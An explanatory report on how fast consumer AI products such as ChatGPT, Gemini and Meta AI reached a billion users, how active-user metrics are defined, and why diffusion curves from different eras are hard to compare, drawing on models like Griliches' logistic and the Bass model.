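# How Fast Consumer AI Products Are Adopted, and How Adoption Is Measured

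## What adoption means and how software users are counted

Adoption is the process of people taking up a new product. For consumer software, the usual evidence is a count of users. Makers of AI products have announced such counts often since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Three companies now report a billion users or more: OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for its chatbot Gemini, and Meta for Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. All three products reached a billion users in less than half the time that Facebook or Instagram took. Companies draw these counts from their own records. Outside firms estimate user numbers from samples of phones and web traffic, and pollsters ask people what they use.

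Different ways of counting users give conflicting results. By the companies' own counts, ChatGPT took longer to reach a billion users (about 44 months from launch) than Gemini (about 41) or Meta AI (20), according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of adults in a February 2026 US survey said they used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini and 14% for Meta AI. Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm that applies one method to every app, also had ChatGPT well ahead of Gemini in May 2026. It called ChatGPT the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*.

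Claims about user numbers can conflict without anyone lying. Much of the conflict comes from parties defining "user" differently.

### What makes a user "active"

The crudest counts are downloads and registrations. A download is one copy of an app fetched from a store, even if no one opens it. A registered user is anyone who has ever created an account. Both totals mostly accumulate, since a person who tried the product once and never came back is still counted. The gap between registered and active users can be large. Twitter had 140 million active users in March 2012 and said later that year that it had 500 million registered ones, as Talking Points Memo reported.

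An active user is a person, account or device that did at least one qualifying action in a stated period. Daily, weekly and monthly active users (DAU, WAU and MAU) are the same count taken over a day, a week or a month. Each company decides which actions qualify, how long the period is, and whether to count people, accounts or devices.

Companies differ widely on what a person must do to count as an active user. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing to US regulators, defines a "daily active person" as a registered and logged-in user who visited at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp on a given day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active only if they sent a message within a seven-day window. Someone who only opens ChatGPT to reread an old answer would therefore be active under Meta's rule but not under OpenAI's. Google gave no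 rule when it announced Gemini's milestone in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). European law can be looser than Meta's or OpenAI's rules. The "active recipients" that platforms must count under the EU's Digital Services Act include people merely exposed to information that a platform hosts and disseminates, according to *Between Search and Platform* (2026).

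The period matters just as much, and the words "daily" and "monthly" don't fully define it. Meta's daily figure is an average over all the days of a month, while OpenAI's regional series covers only the seven days before each month begins. Sometimes a company doesn't state the period. When OpenAI first announced a billion users, on July 31, 2026, it referred only to "active users", CTV News reported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* says the figure covered consumer and enterprise products, including the coding agent Codex, and not just ChatGPT.

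The company's servers record accounts, devices and browser cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning browser) rather than people. Someone with a work account and a private account counts twice, and someone who uses a chatbot without logging in on both a phone and a laptop can look like two visitors. When a family shares a login, several people count as one.

Meta estimates how many people are behind the accounts on its apps. Machine learning models match accounts that seem to belong to the same person, using signals such as device information, internet addresses and user names, and the company calibrates the models against surveys of its users. Meta puts the likely error at about 3%, or around 107 million people in either direction on its March 2026 count of 3.56 billion daily active people, and warns that the true error could be larger. WhatsApp accounts are harder to match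 than those on the other apps because encryption hides most of the signals. Meta also acknowledges that its counts have sometimes exceeded outside estimates of how many people were online. These estimates cover the apps as a whole, not Meta AI inside them.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in its 2025 study of ChatGPT use. The totals might double-count some logged-out users across devices and some people with several accounts, as Ars Technica reported in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes how the same admission prompted new doubts in December 2026 about the company's latest figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Such duplicates raise the count, but the admission doesn't include how many there are. It is therefore a reason to treat the total as approximate, but gives little reason to prefer any particular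 lower figure.

### One product, three headlines

Even when the action and the unit are fixed, the choice of period can change the headline user count several-fold. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom 100 use it every day, 200 once a week, and 700 once a month, on random days. In a 30-day month, a once-a-month user has a 7 in 30 chance of using the product in any given week and a 1 in 30 chance on any given day. A once-a-week user has a 1 in 7 chance of using it on any given day.

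| Habit | People | Active in the month | Active in a given week | Active on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Once a week | 200 | 200 | 200 | 29 |
| Once a month | 700 | 700 | 163 | 23 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 (MAU) | 463 (WAU) | 152 (DAU) |

The company could truthfully announce 1,000, 463 or 152 users, depending on whether it counts by month, week or day. The growth rate also depends on the measure. If the once-a-month group doubles to 1,400 and nobody else changes their habits, MAU rises by 70%, WAU by 35% and DAU by 15%.

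No fixed rate converts one measure into another, because the ratio depends on how often people use the product. The three counts would be equal if everyone used it daily, but if everyone used it once a month, MAU would be thirty times DAU and more than four times WAU. The order of the counts never reverses, however. A product's MAU, for example, can't be smaller than its WAU for any week within that month, because anyone active in the week is also active in the month.

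Part of the difference in how long the products took to reach a billion users comes from how the companies count them. OpenAI's billion is weekly, while Google's and Meta's are monthly, so ChatGPT must have had a billion monthly users by the time it had a billion weekly ones. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, 41 or 42 months after launch. Gemini took about 41 months. The comparison is rough because it mixes an outside estimate with a company's own count, but the two products appear to have taken about the same time. The difference in counting does not explain why Meta AI took 20 months.

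### Reach and intensity

Reach is how many people use a product at all, and intensity is how much each of them uses it. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins. MAU measures almost only reach. In the example above, the 100 daily users make up a tenth of MAU but about two thirds of the total days of use, summed across users.

Real users are uneven in much the same way. A survey of six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), found that for the four most popular AI systems many users came only monthly, or had tried the thing once or twice ever. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median person had held 60 conversations and the mean was about 162, so a minority of heavy users pulled the average far above the typical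 case. (They recruited through a site for paid online micro-tasks, so the sample probably leans toward people who are comfortable with software.)

The two margins can also move separately. OpenAI reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. A count of users would not capture this growth. How well a count of active days indicates intensity seems to depend on the product. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with more active days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. In WildChat, a public research collection of chatbot conversations, these measures jumped between people active on one day and people active on more than one, but did not rise steadily after that.

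### Embedded features and incidental use

A standalone product, such as ChatGPT, is an app or site that a person must open to use the AI. An embedded feature is an AI function inside a product that people already use for something else. One example is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that they have over 2.5 billion monthly active users, more than twice the figure for ChatGPT, but it would be odd to say that someone who searched for a train time had adopted AI Overviews.

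In the train-time case, the person didn't intend to use the AI. Use is deliberate when the person meant to invoke the AI, and incidental when a company records it because the feature appeared automatically or somebody triggered it by accident. This distinction doesn't match the one between standalone and embedded products, because a person can open WhatsApp specifically to ask Meta AI a question, which is as deliberate as asking ChatGPT. The total for an embedded feature therefore mixes deliberate and incidental use, and the proportions can't be worked out from the total alone. Meta AI is the obvious candidate for this problem. NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users* reports that those users were spread across all of Meta's apps, and that Zuckerberg announced the figure only a month after the company released a separate app for the assistant.

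In the Reuters Institute survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used some generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over, and ChatGPT use accounted for most of that gap. Age differences were minimal for Meta AI and Copilot, which the institute thinks is probably because both are built into widely used products. This pattern fits about equally well with older people coming across these tools by accident and with older people choosing to use a chatbot once it is a tap away.

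Researchers who want to study deliberate use can limit themselves to a standalone product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella do this, and they call their work a study of ChatGPT use rather than AI use because it leaves out people who encounter AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

Google's social network, Google+, raised the same ambiguity long before chatbots. In *Google+*, Gundotra (2012), a senior vice president of the company, reported that more than 500 million people had upgraded their accounts, 235 million were active "across Google", and 135 million were active in the stream, the network's own feed of posts. The 235 million included anyone who had used a Google+ feature anywhere in Google at least once in the month. MarTech's *Google+ Hits 135 Million "In Stream" Users* (2012) called these people "layer users" and counted only the 135 million as real Google+ users. The three figures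 are a registered count, an embedded count and something close to a standalone count for the same product on the same day, and the largest is nearly four times the smallest.

Placement inside a popular app is also a confounder, a factor other than demand for the product that changes its measured growth. The most obvious confounder is the number of people online. If two products each win over one in ten internet users, the one launched when 500 million people are online gets 50 million users, while the one launched when five billion are online gets 500 million. The second looks ten times as successful, even though people wanted both equally.

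### From hits to daily users

Counting active users is a fairly recent practice. In *AI metrics*, Evans recalls that people in the early days of the web talked about "hits", which were file transfers from a server. Every button on a page was a separate image file, so a site could raise its hits by adding buttons. Social networks first counted registered users, then MAU, and later DAU and the ratio of DAU to MAU, which is the share of the monthly audience that visits on an average day (15% in the example of 1,000 people). Because the change was gradual, older records are less clear. The News in Data notes that Facebook's figures before 2012 and Instagram's early ones were announced "active users" or registrations, not formal monthly counts.

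Even after better measures became available, companies were still tempted to choose the most flattering one. Evans says everyone picks the metric that makes them look best, and gives the example of Apple promoting the number of apps in its store while Google promoted cumulative activations of Android phones. Meta did something similar in October 2026. It reported 3.64 billion daily users for its established apps, but for Muse, an AI agent launched in August, Zuckerberg gave the number of people who had set up accounts, which was more than 10 million (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Counting accounts suits a new product because the total doesn't fall when people try it and stop using it.

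OpenAI is a less clear case. Evans considers weekly active users a weak measure, because a tool somebody uses once a week isn't changing their life, and he suspects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, knows this. But a company that only wanted the biggest number would publish monthly active users, which can't be lower and is almost certainly higher. Perhaps OpenAI prefers the weekly figure because it suggests habit, which a monthly figure doesn't, and reaches a billion sooner than a daily figure would.

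Companies also choose when to stop publishing new user figures. Twitter's reported monthly users peaked at around 336 million in early 2018, and it later stopped publishing the number. Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025, and five months later it still reported "more than a billion" (Meta, 2025).

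## Why growth curves from different decades are hard to compare

Claims that one product grew faster than another usually rest on time to threshold, the time from launch to a round number of users such as 100 million or one billion. Economists and marketing researchers, who have studied the spread of new products (diffusion) since at least the 1950s, mostly plot the share of a population that has adopted a product against time. This diffusion curve is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as the product runs out of potential adopters. Unlike a share, a count of users depends on the size of the population that could adopt the product.

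### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary seed with hybrid corn, which breeders made by crossing selected inbred lines. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, an economics dissertation, tried to explain why some states took it up so much earlier than others. In Iowa the hybrid share of corn acreage went from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while the southern states started later and moved more slowly. Griliches fitted one S-shaped formula, the logistic, to 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

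P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed at time t, in years. K is the ceiling, the percentage at which the curve levels off. The slope, b, sets how quickly the acreage approaches that ceiling. The constant a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Growth at any moment is proportional to both the acreage already converted and the distance left to the ceiling, so it is slow at both ends and fastest in the middle.

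Rearranging the formula gives a straight line, ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt, where ln is the natural logarithm. If Iowa's ceiling was 100%, the left side rises from −2.75 in 1935 to 2.20 in 1940, so b is about 1 a year. A curve with that slope takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, regardless of the state's size or when adoption began.

Griliches took the date at which a curve passed 10% as its "origin", and he found different causes for the origin and the slope. The origin depended on "availability". Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each region, and seed producers went first where the market was dense and the costs of developing and selling seed were low. Once the seed was on sale, the slope and the ceiling depended on "acceptance", which was at least partly a matter of how much farmers gained by switching. Time to threshold combines availability and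 acceptance. A southern farmer who planted ordinary seed in 1935 may have done so because no hybrid suited his land, not because he had turned hybrids down.

The ceiling of a growth curve, K, is hard to estimate early. Griliches tried different values of K on graph paper until the points lay roughly on a line, which worked because most of the adoption had already happened. Near the start, adoption (P) is so far below K that growth looks exponential, and products with very different ceilings look much the same. Griliches called the curve a "summary device" a little more sophisticated than an average. Years later, he noted that time in it was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises as the years pass and leaves out what people do to make it rise.

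### The Bass model

Frank Bass supplied such an account in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested it on eleven consumer durables. His assumption was that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. In its usual form the model is:

n(t) = [p + q × N(t)/m] × [m − N(t)]

Here n(t) is the number of people adopting per year at time t, N(t) is the number who have adopted so far, and m is the market size, meaning everyone who will eventually adopt. The first bracket is the chance, per year, that someone who hasn't yet adopted does so, and the second is the number of people still to adopt. That chance has a fixed part, the innovation rate p, and a part that grows with the number of existing users, governed by the imitation rate q. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*,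 describe p as outside influence, such as advertising, and q as the influence of adopters on everyone else.

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 a year, a person's chance of adopting is 1% a year at launch and 26% a year once half the market has adopted. Both values fall within the average ranges that *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives, which are 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q.

Solving the equation for the time at which a product reaches a share F of its market gives:

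t = ln[(1 + (q/p) × F) / (1 − F)] / (p + q)

Market size, m, enters this only through F, which is N divided by m. The time a product takes to reach a given share therefore depends only on how people behave, but the time it takes to reach a round number of users also depends on market size, which determines what share that number represents.

| Market size | 100 million as a share | Years to 10% of the market | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion |
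|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 3.7 | 3.7 | Never quite |
| 2 billion | 5% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 6 billion | 1.7% | 3.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The time a product takes to reach a threshold partly measures the size of its market. People behave identically in every row, yet the product with six billion potential users reaches 100 million in a third of the time that the product with one billion needs. The product with one billion would need a p of about 0.063, more than six times as high, to get there as quickly.

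The market, m, is the number of people who will eventually adopt, which is smaller than the number of people online and varies by place. Talukdar, Sudhir and Ainslie, in *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries*, put average market potential at 17% in developing countries and 52% in developed ones. m also changes over time, since the number of people online kept rising while Facebook grew. Yet Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, list a constant market among the model's assumptions, along with the absence of repeat purchases. The model counts first purchases and never subtracts people who stop using the product, so N is closer to a total of registered users than to the monthly or weekly active users that AI companies announce, which can fall.

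### Devices, prices, friends and dates

Apart from differences in market size, comparisons are confounded because many earlier technologies had to wait for other things to exist. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops, and multimedia software needed more powerful personal computers. Evans points out that a user of generative AI doesn't have to buy a device or wait for a telephone company to build broadband or 3G. The first Macintosh cost about $7,850 in today's money and the first iPhone about $800, whereas a chatbot is, for its user, "just" a website or an app. Part of the time the Macintosh and the iPhone took to spread went into building the audience that was already available to ChatGPT at launch.

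Price measurably affects when growth begins. Peres and colleagues report a study by Golder and Tellis of 31 successful American product categories, from the automobile to satellite television. For categories introduced after the Second World War, sales took off (rose sharply for the first time) after six years on average. At takeoff, the typical price was 63% of the original, and 1.7% of the potential market had bought. A free product can take off without a fall in price.

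Falling prices can produce an S-curve by themselves. If many people have middling incomes and a few are much richer, a steadily falling price brings in a few buyers, then many, then the rest, even if nobody imitates anyone. *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* adds price and advertising to the Bass model as a factor that multiplies each person's chance of adopting. When price falls by the same percentage every year, that factor is constant, and researchers can't distinguish its effect from higher p and q using sales data. The estimate of q, the imitation rate, for a household appliance may therefore include the effect of years of price cuts. Comparing it with the rate for a free website doesn't isolate differences in how much people influence one another.

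A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Facebook was of little use to someone whose friends weren't on it. Chatbots mostly don't have this problem, because they work well even for someone whose friends have never heard of them. Researchers disagree about whether network effects always make the older product look slow by comparison. Peres and colleagues describe slow early growth, while people wait to see whether others will join, followed by a surge once enough have done so. If that is right, network effects slowed Facebook's early growth and may have sped up its later growth, so a comparison with a chatbot could be biased against Facebook at 100 million users and in its favor at a billion.

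Facebook also excluded most people at first by admitting only university students. The Bass example shows how much this can delay growth. Suppose that, in the market of one billion, a company admits only 50 million people for the first two years. It ends those two years with about 1.7 million users and reaches 100 million after 5.6 years instead of 3.7, so the two-year restriction delays it by 1.9 years. The real delay may be shorter, because countries that get a product late tend to adopt it faster, having watched others use it. Marketing researchers call entering countries one after another a "waterfall" strategy and entering them all at once a "sprinkler". In one model that Peres and colleagues cite, the waterfall is the better strategy when the fixed costs of entering a market are high and competition is weak, but neither condition seems to fit the market for chatbots.

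A growth curve also depends on its starting date, and companies choose when to release a product and whether to call an early test a launch. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's development and its launch, which was long for consumer durables. In their data, products with a longer wait had a lower p, meaning a slower start, and a later peak in sales, though perhaps the products that were hard to get ready were also hard to sell. A new name can also change the apparent starting date. Google opened its chatbot to the public as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024, so its time to a billion users would be nearly a year shorter if measured from the renaming.

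### Is an unfair comparison worth making?

Evans recognizes that the hardware already existed and billions of people were already online, but he still thinks the comparison is worth making. He argues that "unfair comparisons are often the best kind", as long as the person making them knows they are unfair. AI companies are growing by using what others built, and he sees the same pattern at the chip maker Nvidia, which could raise its sales so fast because contract manufacturers had spent decades building factories.

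This seems right, but it depends on what the comparison is for. A school that has to rethink homework needs to know how soon most of its pupils will have a chatbot. It doesn't matter to the school whether they have one because they badly wanted it or because they already owned phones, so the raw speed of adoption is the right number to use, despite the confounders. But readers often take that speed as evidence that people wanted chatbots more than they had wanted telephones or computers, and it is poor evidence for that.

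### The products missing from the list

Lists of the "fastest ever" products include only products that reached the threshold, which is a separate problem that better data on each product wouldn't fix. Lilien and colleagues call this problem "success bias" and warn forecasters that most past data describe innovations that succeeded, so a forecast based on them will look favourable for almost any new product. They add that little is known about the sales patterns of innovations that failed.

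Recent products on a list of those with a billion users are bound to look fast, because slower ones haven't had time to qualify. A product launched in November 2022 can appear on a list drawn up in December 2026 only if it reached a billion users within about four years, while one launched in 2004 had 22 years. The average time for recent entries would therefore be short even if the way products spread had not changed. The record time can also only get shorter. And if companies launch more products than they used to, the fastest recent product will probably beat the fastest older one simply because there were more attempts.

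A fairer test would include every product launched in a given period, even the failures, and measure what fraction reached a fixed share of their market within a set time, such as three years. Even this would not distinguish lasting successes from temporary ones. Google+ would have been on many lists of fast-growing products a year and a half after its launch, but Google closed it to consumers in 2019.

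### Do all technologies now spread faster?

In *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), Van den Bulte called the idea that new products spread faster over time a "popular contention" with rather scant evidence behind it. He tested it on 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He defined speed as the time a product takes to go from one level of penetration (the share of households that own it) to a higher one, a measure that population growth doesn't distort because it uses shares. According to Peres and colleagues, he found that diffusion accelerated by about 2% a year between 1946 and 1980, which compounds to roughly double the speed over those 34 years.

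The evidence is less consistent for successive generations of the same technology. Several studies, including one of four generations of personal computers, found no change in growth rates from one generation to the next. After studying 12 product categories, Peres, Muller and Stremersch suggested a way to reconcile the findings: newer generations take off sooner but then grow no faster than earlier ones did. If that holds more widely, a short time to 100 million users is weak evidence of how steep the rest of the curve will be.

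Economists have asked a similar question about whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and the newer ones sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated adoption lag from intensity of use, which a single curve combines. The adoption lag is how long a technology takes to arrive in a country after its invention. Comin and Mestieri infer it from the bend in the curve, because growth slows as a technology ages, and a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. Intensity is how much the country uses the technology once it arrives, and it is inferred from the height of the curve after allowing for income.

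The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Lags shrank everywhere, and they shrank faster outside the West, so poorer countries got new technologies with less and less delay. But non-Western countries used the average technology at 47% of the Western level, and this gap was wider for newer technologies than for older ones. A technology can therefore arrive sooner than its predecessors did and still leave more countries far behind in how much they use it.

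Growth curves also change shape when they measure how much each adopter uses a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that these curves don't follow the logistic S-shape. This makes sense because a person can adopt a telephone only once but can keep making more calls. There is therefore little historical support for fitting a logistic curve to the volume of AI use rather than to the number of users.

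These lags are quite uncertain. Only 65% of the estimates passed Comin and Mestieri's tests of plausibility and precision. Their sample also includes only technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries, so it has the same problem as "fastest ever" lists. A technology from the 1980s qualified only if it had spread within a couple of decades, while the spindle had two centuries to do so. This selection effect may explain some of the measured acceleration, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 130 years to 6.

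In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added six newer technologies and got a similar overall average of 41 years. The additions refute the claim that everything now spreads faster.

| Technology | Where the clock starts | What the data count | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | Electricity generated | 56 |
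| Electric vehicles | 1973, General Motors prototype | Vehicles in stock | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978, first reliable multi-megawatt turbine | Electricity generated | 23 |
| 2G mobile | 1991, launch in Finland | People within network coverage | 8 |
| 3G mobile | 2001, public launch in Japan | People within network coverage | 7 |
| 4G mobile | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | People within network coverage | 2 |

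Solar power took longer to arrive than the telegraph, a technology of the 1830s with an average lag of 51 years, and electric vehicles took longer than passenger aviation (28). But the lags in the table aren't directly comparable. Those for solar power and electric vehicles start at a laboratory cell and a prototype, while those for mobile networks start when customers could sign up. The mobile figures also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they measure what Griliches called availability rather than acceptance.

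Fink and colleagues find that, among technologies invented after 1990, adoption lags shortened by 5.7% with each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% among earlier technologies. For the newer group, developing countries have also closed the gap with rich countries in intensity of use, and for 4G they have overtaken them. But the post-1990 group consists entirely of 2G, 3G and 4G, so these findings mainly reflect how quickly operators put up masts for three generations of mobile network and are hard to extend to technology in general.

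The evidence supports only the narrower claims that technologies on average reach countries sooner than they did a century ago, and that household products in the United States spread faster in the later twentieth century. Products that run on equipment people already own are probably the extreme case. Fink and colleagues note that the United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide generative AI traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. Comin and his co-authors measured the lag between countries in decades, but for a website it can shrink to weeks, at least where people are online and the company allows them in. Traffic shares don't show whether use will even out as well, because a country can have a large share if many people there each use the product a little.

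## User counts announced by companies, from launch to a billion

In February 2023 news outlets reported an estimate by UBS, a Swiss bank, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, faster than any consumer app before it. People still repeat the claim, often as though OpenAI had announced it, but OpenAI did not announce 100 million users until nine months after those reports.

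### Where "100 million in two months" came from

According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), UBS put ChatGPT at 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. Its research note cited an estimate from Similarweb, a firm that tracks website traffic, that about 13 million unique visitors used ChatGPT on an average day that month, more than double the December level. Mezha.Media, citing the same note, reports that ChatGPT had 57 million users in its first month.

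Thirteen million visitors a day could mean a monthly total anywhere from 13 million people, if the same people came back every day, to about 400 million, if nobody came twice. A total of 100 million implies that the average visitor used ChatGPT on about four days in January, which is believable for a new product that many people were trying out. The estimate was probably more complete than a similar one would be today, because ChatGPT had no mobile app until May 2023 and nearly everyone reached it through the website. But some visitors may never have sent a message, which OpenAI requires before it counts someone as an active user.

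OpenAI's own figure came on November 6, 2023, when Altman announced 100 million weekly users at the company's first developer conference, as reported by Brady (2023), in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*. That doesn't contradict UBS, because a weekly count is smaller than a monthly one. If 13 million people came on an average day in January, at most 91 million could have come in an average week, and only if nobody came twice. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 15% of the month's users were active on a given day and 46% in a given week. A similar pattern would give ChatGPT roughly 45 million weekly users in January 2023, so its weekly audience would have about doubled by November. (Even the November figure may have been slightly early. OpenAI's later study of its consumer plans has them passing 100 million weekly users in early 2024, according to *What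 do people actually use ChatGPT for*.)

ChatGPT's rank depends on which count is used. UBS estimated that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram took two and a half years. ChatGPT was much faster than both on UBS's estimate, but on OpenAI's count it took eleven months, two more than TikTok. That comparison is unfair to ChatGPT because OpenAI counted weekly users and UBS counted monthly ones. A product with 100 million weekly users in its eleventh month had almost certainly passed 100 million monthly users well before its ninth, so ChatGPT was probably still faster than TikTok even if UBS's estimate was off by several months.

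The claim "fastest in history" is harder to defend, because Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* names two plausible exceptions. One is the game Pokémon Go, though its 100 million were downloads, not monthly users. The other is Threads, the social network that Meta launched in 2023 for people who already had Instagram accounts. In a funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called itself the fastest technology platform to reach both 10 million and 100 million users, without giving a period for either figure.

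### ChatGPT's announced series

From November 2023, OpenAI mostly announced weekly users, so its later figures are easier to compare. The last column of the table below shows how long ChatGPT took, on average, to add each additional 100 million weekly users.

| Date | Weekly users announced | Months per 100 million added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 9 |
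| December 2024 | 300 million | 4 |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 2 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 2 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Just under 5 |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 5 to 6 |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Less than 1 |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | No increase announced |

A company spokesperson confirmed the 200 million figure to Roth, in *ChatGPT's weekly users have doubled in less than a year*, and another gave Fortune (2025) the totals for December 2024 and February 2025. The 800 million figure appears on OpenAI's (2025) page for its 2025 developer conference, and the 900 million figure comes from an announcement covered in eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Nearly all of these are round numbers preceded by "more than", so they are minimums. Each date is when OpenAI announced the figure, often at a product event,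 not when ChatGPT reached it.

Executives' remarks between announcements are less reliable. In April 2025 Altman suggested that the user base had doubled in a few weeks and that "something like 10% of the world" used OpenAI's systems a lot. Ten percent of the world was then a little over 800 million people, a number OpenAI didn't announce until October. Epoch AI, drawing on reports in the technology news site The Information, puts the April total at 500 million. A viral image generator had just brought in many new users, so Altman may have been describing a real surge, but the weekly count cannot have doubled from February's 400 million.

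Growth slowed after October 2025. The Information reported in the summer of 2026, from figures that OpenAI had shared internally, that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about to do so seven months late. (CTV News, citing several US outlets, reported a later target, saying that OpenAI had expected the milestone "earlier this year".) The end-of-2025 target was ambitious even at the time, because at the pace of February to October 2025, 100 million more users every two months, ChatGPT would have reached a billion in about February 2026. It took until August because the pace then fell by more than half. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) attributes the delay partly to competition from Gemini and from cheaper Chinese models. ChatGPT may also have been running short of people who were easy to win over,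 as the S-shaped curve would predict.

The next 200 million users are harder to explain. OpenAI reported a billion weekly users in August and 1.2 billion at its developer conference in late September, so after ten months of slow growth ChatGPT's audience apparently grew by a fifth in under two months. On November 2 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave 1.2 billion again and said ChatGPT had added 200 million users in the previous 60 days, or about 100 million every 30 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Since OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion five weeks earlier, most of that growth must have come in the first half of those 60 days. At Fry's pace ChatGPT would have had about 1.3 billion weekly users by early December, but OpenAI still said "more than 1.2 billion" at a press briefing then, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

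The jump in September 2026 may reflect real growth, since schools and universities reopen then in much of the world. A change in what OpenAI counts could also have produced it. Radar Digital points out that nobody outside the company knows when it began to include logged-out visitors in its public totals, or whether it still uses the method that its 2025 study described. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed its method that month, but one unexplained jump is weak evidence that growth has sped up again. The jump also matters little for measuring how long ChatGPT took to reach a billion users, because it had already done so.

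### Which product reached a billion?

OpenAI's announcements leave unclear which products people were using. On July 31, 2026, the company announced a billion "active users" without stating a period. According to CTV News, that figure included users of Codex and of ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT that can operate other applications. ChatGPT alone reached a billion weekly users only in August, so the July figure must have covered a longer period than a week, more products than ChatGPT, or both. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about advertising published on August 31, was the first to specify a billion weekly users of ChatGPT.

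The September figure, announced a month later, was ambiguous in the same way. The News in Data quotes OpenAI as saying "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which sounds like a total for several products. But IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported from the same event that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion and that ChatGPT Work and Codex together had more than 35 million. If those are the only products in question, the difference is fairly small. Even if the 1.2 billion included all 35 million of those users and none of them also used ordinary ChatGPT, removing them would leave about 1.17 billion, or 3% less.

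### Months from launch to a billion

The News in Data compared ChatGPT with four large social apps, counting from each product's launch. The table omits Twitter, one of the four, because it never reached a billion users.

| Product | Start | A billion reached | Months | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | September 2017, outside China | Autumn 2021 | 49 | Monthly |
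| Instagram | October 2010 | Mid-2018 | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | February 2004, at Harvard only | September 2012 | 103 | Monthly |

(Gemini and Meta AI would both come above ChatGPT by their companies' monthly counts, but Google and Meta built them into products that billions of people already used.)

Counting monthly users for every product shortens ChatGPT's time to a billion and leaves the other three products' times unchanged. By app-panel estimates, ChatGPT reaches a billion monthly users in May or June 2026, around 42 months after launch. The rankings stay the same, but ChatGPT's lead over TikTok grows from five months to about seven.

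ChatGPT's lead over TikTok is too small to be certain. TikTok rarely published user numbers, so The News in Data pieced its history together from a report in January 2018, a court filing and a leaked advertising deck from 2020, and an announcement in 2021. The 49 months end with that announcement. If TikTok had passed a billion users six months earlier, it would be level with ChatGPT or slightly ahead.

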